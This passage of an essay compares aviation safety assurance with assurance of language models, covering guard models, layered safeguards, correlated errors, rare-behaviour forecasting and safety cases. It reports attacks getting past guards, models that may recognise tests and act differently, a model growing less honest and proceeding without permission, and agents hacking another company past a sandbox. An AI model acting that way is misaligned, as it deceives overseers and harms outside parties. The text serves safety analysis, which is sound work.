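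Designers disagree about which sensors a monitor should use. Rushby and two colleagues argued in 2020 that the main system's perception will "surely be better resourced and more capable" than a monitor's, and proposed that monitors use the same sensor inputs to build a model of the surroundings. A monitor that shares the main system's view of the road can stop a car from steering into a cyclist only if the system has detected the cyclist. A separate radar might detect a cyclist that the system has missed, even if the radar is generally less accurate than the cameras. The better choice depends on whether the main system is more likely to misjudge what it detects or to miss something. Designers of driverless cars have good reason to use both kinds of monitor.

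In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) complain that as systems contain more learned components, attention is moving from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and argue that it should move the other way. They are right wherever a few reliable measurements are enough to define the danger, because a small, well-checked program can then support a much stronger claim than any test of a network. Where the danger is visible only in an image, the network must still be measured, however good the guards are. The system's failure rate then depends mainly on how often its perception components miss the same object, and the tests described in the previous section can demonstrate only moderately low rates.

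### What regulators ask for

Aviation regulators are developing requirements for both the learned component and the system around it. The existing probability targets apply to the aircraft as a whole. A catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable whether or not a neural network contributes to it, and EASA states that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". Regulators have not settled what evidence developers should provide for the learned component.

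EASA addresses this in a series of concept papers, which add a process called learning assurance that covers the data, the training and the testing of the finished model. One paper has a chapter on mitigating the risk that remains when this evidence is not enough, and a monitor is an obvious way to do that. The papers are guidance, but EASA says it already applies them to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design.

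EASA's papers classify applications by the role of the human, not by the severity of a failure. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems work with them. A low level does not by itself mean a mild failure condition, because a Level 1 system could contribute to a catastrophe if a pilot followed its bad advice. The latest draft, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds Level 3, in which the person may supervise remotely or be absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Fenn and colleagues noted in 2023 that EASA's first paper, from 2021, did not yet support highly critical applications.

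EASA has also begun to turn this guidance into rules. It published the proposal NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation was to last three months, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. EASA expects the new specifications to maintain the current level of safety, so they would add to the probability targets rather than replace them.

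The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes a learned system, whose model stays fixed after training, from a learning system, which continues to change in service. The FAA plans to proceed in small steps and gain experience with lower-risk uses first. The roadmap does not permanently exclude any severity class, but it sets no process standard or probability target, and it gives manufacturers no ready-made way to certify a network whose failure could be catastrophic.

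The missing process may come from industry. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have spent several years drafting a joint standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Like DO-178C, it is a process standard, and following it would not establish a failure rate. Fenn and colleagues, two of whom sit on the committee, wrote in 2023 that it remained to be seen whether regulators would accept the standard. They also observed that its guidance on architecture was largely implicit, although the architecture a developer chooses largely determines how much they must prove about the network.

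NASA, the FAA and industry specialists developed a more flexible alternative, the Overarching Properties, for approving aircraft systems, including conventional ones. The applicant must show that the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs, that the product behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions, and that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. The approach prescribes no development process or probability and is not limited to particular severity classes.

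The first two properties are hard to show for a learned component, because developers often use a network when they cannot fully specify the required behaviour. A monitored design makes this easier. The applicant can specify that the aircraft must stay on the taxiway, show that the monitor and brakes enforce this, and make a much weaker claim about the steering network.

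## Whether these arguments carry over to general-purpose AI models

The taxiway monitor works because its designers can state the danger as a distance in metres. Few dangers from a general-purpose AI model are that simple to state. A large language model is a network that learns from text to predict what comes next. People use the same model to draft letters, answer legal questions and write code. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, so it can run programs or send messages on its own.

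Aviation's system-level figures depend on a known operating domain, a design that changes little, and failures that can be counted. They also depend on safeguards failing independently, nobody choosing inputs to cause a failure, and a legal requirement for operators to report incidents. Language models and agents meet some of these conditions partly and others hardly at all.

### Domain, design and counting

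A developer who releases a general-purpose model does not know what people will ask it to do. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses the term "open worlds" for settings where a system will encounter new things even inside its stated domain. The system then has to recognise what is new, and a neural network may fail to do so because it learned to represent only the features that mattered in training.

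Error rates also vary between uses. A guard model is a second network that reads requests or answers and flags forbidden ones. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested a widely used guard model, Llama Guard 3, on two sets of examples. The model missed 15 per cent of violations in the first set and 46 per cent in the second, which consisted of hostile instructions planted in material that an agent reads. The false-alarm rate was about the same in both. An engineer who used the 15 per cent figure in a fault tree for an agent would underestimate the miss rate for such instructions by a factor of about three.

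The design changes quickly too. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, before the end of the month. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the new model had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to continue with a task without asking permission. As with updates to driverless cars, the old version's record would have been a poor guide to the new one. OpenAI's tests caught the change only because the behaviour was common enough to appear in them.

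Failures are easy to count when a question has one right answer, but it is harder to decide whether an agent exceeded its instructions or whether an answer would have helped a criminal. Developers often leave that judgment to another model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested models as judges by treating each judge's own answers as correct. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it has made the same mistake itself. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company.

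### Hostile users and missing reports

Icing and wear occur whether or not they would bring an aircraft down, but a criminal who wants forbidden instructions from an AI model can keep rewording the request until something works. A safeguard's failure rate therefore depends on who is trying to get past it and how hard they try. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured this for a guard model. The guard reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 74 per cent to 3 per cent, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19 per cent of the time. Each figure applies to a particular attack, so neither is a failure rate for the guard in the sense that a pump has one.

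A pump also runs the same way on a test bench as in an aircraft, which may not be true of a model. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left in 2026. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he warns that the latest models may recognise an alignment test and behave quite differently in real use. If so, a larger test of the same kind would only measure more precisely how a model behaves when it recognises a test, not how it behaves in real use.

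OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company handles its obligations under a Californian law on frontier models and the EU's AI Act. Both laws impose new duties on developers to report certain serious incidents to the authorities. But calculating an incident rate also requires knowing how much the models are used. Airlines' flight hours are public, whereas neither law requires a company to publish the total number of requests or hours of agent activity over which its incidents occurred.

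### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Language models are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because developers can measure the probability of a dangerous answer even if it never appears. These models usually generate text by sampling each word at random from probabilities that the model calculates, so the same request may produce a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. Developers can use the calculated probabilities to measure how likely that answer is.

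Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict what will happen when a model receives far more requests than its developers tested. By the formula for failure-free tests, 1,000 requests without a dangerous answer rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, instead measure how close each request came to producing a dangerous answer.

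1. Collect between 100 and 1,000 test requests aimed at one behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. For each request, find the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. For one fixed wording of the answer, this takes a single calculation. Otherwise the developers have to sample many answers.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a trend to them.
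4. Extend the trend to a larger number of requests.

The trend comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, the method assumes that for large n

−log Q(n) = A × n^(−b)

where A and b come from the fit. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks −log Q(n) by the same proportion. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. It should fall by a third again to 2.7 at one request in 10,000, and to 1.8 at one in 100,000. A developer whose best test request worked once in 10,000 attempts should therefore expect a request among the next 100,000 that works about once in 60.

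Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against sets of up to 90,000 requests about chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the most effective request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, and most of the large errors were for tiny probabilities. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the data instead of the extremes, was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the risk in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

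They also forecast the chance of at least one dangerous output across a deployment of up to 500,000 requests. This chance can be high even when each request is unlikely to produce one. If each of 500,000 requests has a 1 in 500,000 chance of producing a dangerous output, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. Forecasts based on 1,000 test requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

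The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, so it doesn't cover people who adapt their attempts to the model. The largest deployments in the study were partly artificial, because the researchers built them by drawing repeatedly from a pool of 100,000 requests. Companies handle billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues point out that reaching that scale takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph, but nobody has checked whether the trend continues that far.

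A trend fitted to ten requests also contains no information about kinds of request the test did not include. Suppose one request in 50,000 is in an unusual format that works half the time. A test of 1,000 requests has only a 2 per cent chance of including one. A high forecast is therefore a good reason to delay a release, but a low one might mean only that the test missed the dangerous cases.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

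Developers who cannot make one safeguard reliable enough usually add others. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which a combination of safety techniques has a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ if they fail independently. As with an aircraft's two flight-control channels, that figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

Kim and colleagues tested the assumption on existing answers to multiple-choice questions. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if models picked wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and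 so did more accurate models, even those of different designs from different companies. Replacing a weak checker with a stronger one may therefore make its errors more like those of the model it checks.

Models whose errors are independent can still agree more often than random guessing would predict, because many questions have one wrong option that tempts nearly everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option is. They compared all 703 pairs of 38 models on ten sets of questions. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected from independent errors and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how similarly two models write by how much space a compression program saves when it compresses their texts together. Shared errors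 scored 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that differed most. Choosing models that write differently could therefore roughly halve the excess agreement, but the study shows only an association and did not test any safeguards.

However, a safety calculation should not include their correction, because the system fails whenever the model and its checker make the same mistake, whatever made that mistake likely. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for programs, where some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

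*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much correlated errors can reduce the benefit of combining models. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. All 15 were wrong on 1.6 per cent of questions. If each model had been wrong half the time and their errors had been independent, all 15 would have failed together on only about one question in 33,000.

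Agreement between confident models is not much more reassuring. In a small exploratory comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that an OpenAI model and three Anthropic models all gave wrong answers to six of 46 difficult science questions. When models from both companies chose the same wrong answer, they tended to be highly confident.

### Layers of safeguards

These studies concern wrong answers, and safeguards might differ more from one another than models do. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven, including a guard model, filters on the text of a request and detectors that read the model's internal signals. For two safeguards that see the same request, the probability that both fail is

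P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their separate failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each fails on 10 per cent of hostile requests, independence gives 1 per cent for both. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 5.5 per cent.

The researchers ran the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards. The two runs succeeded on much the same harmful tasks, with a correlation of 0.62. They then attacked each safeguard separately, and could not distinguish the correlation between any pair from 0.62. Much of the overlap arose because some tasks are easier than others to get past any defence. The measurements were imprecise and came from two small, fairly old models, so they do not show how safeguard failures would overlap on a current commercial model. But multiplying the separately measured failure rates underestimated the complete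 stack's failure rate in every comparison precise enough to tell. It also underestimated how often the stack refused harmless requests, predicting 60 per cent when the true figure was 83 per cent.

Isolation can also fail. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the July 2026 incident, in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, showed why it should not rely on sandboxes (closed test environments) alone.

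OpenAI now uses its strongest models to test whether they can reach the internet or communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from. This resembles the search for common causes of failure in an aircraft. It can find and remove shared weaknesses, but it does not give a value for ρ.

### Safety cases

Without trustworthy rates, developers have turned to safety cases, a more general form of argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain in this way why their systems are "safe enough", meaning that they do not pose unacceptable risk. This definition leaves open how much risk is unacceptable.

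OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

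The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says that the main technical steps developers should take are to avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, track whether it recognises tests, attack their own containment to find gaps, and keep records that nobody can alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each case, that any one of them should be able to veto the run, and that training should pause automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time.

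Most of these items specify work to be done, as DO-178C does for flight software, rather than a permitted rate of harm. They share a weakness with other process standards, which is that a team could do everything on the list and still train a dangerous model. They also apply only to training, so the decision to release a model needs a further argument. And the reviewers work for the company developing the model, just as many of the people who approved parts of the 787 and the 737 MAX worked for Boeing.

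In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims over four months:

- training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

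Listing the claims separately shows how they depend on one another. A clean record of internal use is weak evidence unless the reasoning would be detectable, so an assessor who doubts the fourth claim must also doubt the third. A single overall probability would hide that link. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

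### The argument over numbers

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed in 2024 that AI companies should state how much risk is too much. For example, a company might limit how many percentage points its model may add to the probability of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. Probabilistic risk assessment would then estimate the risk by tracing the steps that lead to the harm and combining their probabilities, much as a fault tree does.

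Outsiders can hold a company to a stated numerical limit. By contrast, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm once a model reaches a High level of capability, and two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a model complies. A numerical limit also lets people calculate the effect of scale. At two billion requests a day, one harmful answer in ten million requests amounts to 200 harmful answers daily.

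Critics reply that such figures would be falsely precise. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objected that Anthropic's first safety framework lacked a rigorous justification for its specific quantitative thresholds. She also pointed out that a model might contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, through a long chain of causes. Estimating the probability of such a chain means multiplying guesses about each step. If there are five steps and each guess could be wrong by a factor of ten, the product could be wrong by a factor of 100,000.

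Defenders of risk estimates can answer that analysts may report a range, and that even a rough calculation shows which step matters most, as Apostolakis argued for nuclear plants. Koessler and her colleagues accept that the estimates are unreliable. They recommend basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards, and using risk thresholds to help set them.

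Capability is easier to measure than risk, but choosing the measure is difficult. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits in November 2026. Developers would set them partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI publishes.

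A perplexity limit would resemble the life limit of an engine disc, since both are fixed thresholds rather than probabilities of harm. But engineers set a disc's limit by testing specimens until they crack, and no comparable experiment links perplexity to loss of control. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity and basing the first limit on whether developers can reliably monitor the model, which is more closely related to the danger than perplexity is.

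The critics have the better argument about any single figure for the probability of an AI catastrophe. A company should still say how much risk it would accept, because it makes that judgment whenever it releases a model. Aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ also began as a rough estimate.

### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

The dispute matters much less for harms that are common and limited. Suppose a law firm uses a model to draft answers to clients' questions, and its lawyers check a random sample of 1,000. If they find 95 wrong, the error rate is between about 7.7 and 11.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The firm can repeat the check for each new version and stop using the model if the rate is too high. Using the model this way restores most of the conditions that aviation relies on: a narrow domain, countable errors, few hostile users and the firm's own record of incidents. The firm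 still has to work out how many wrong answers would harm a client.

Usage data cannot do the same for catastrophes. Suppose a model handles two billion requests a day and would contribute to a catastrophe once in a trillion requests, or about every 500 days. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than this would take three trillion requests without a catastrophe, or about four years. The company would probably have replaced the model several times by then, and the first failure observed could itself be a catastrophe.

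Robinson makes a similar objection to releasing models and fixing problems as they appear. In Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argues that laboratories have far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear plants or aviation, although an irreversible loss of control would do more harm than any meltdown. Gradual release is a poor method for dealing with irreversible harms, though it does supply evidence about ordinary errors, just as airlines learn from aircraft in service.

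For those harms, the single-failure rule carries over better than the probability targets, because it can be applied without knowing a failure rate. A developer would design the system to remain safe if any one safeguard failed. OpenAI's decision to train its frontier models without live internet access partly follows this reasoning, since a model that escapes its sandbox should still be unable to reach other organisations' computers. The developer must still show that one weakness could not defeat both the sandbox and the block on internet access.
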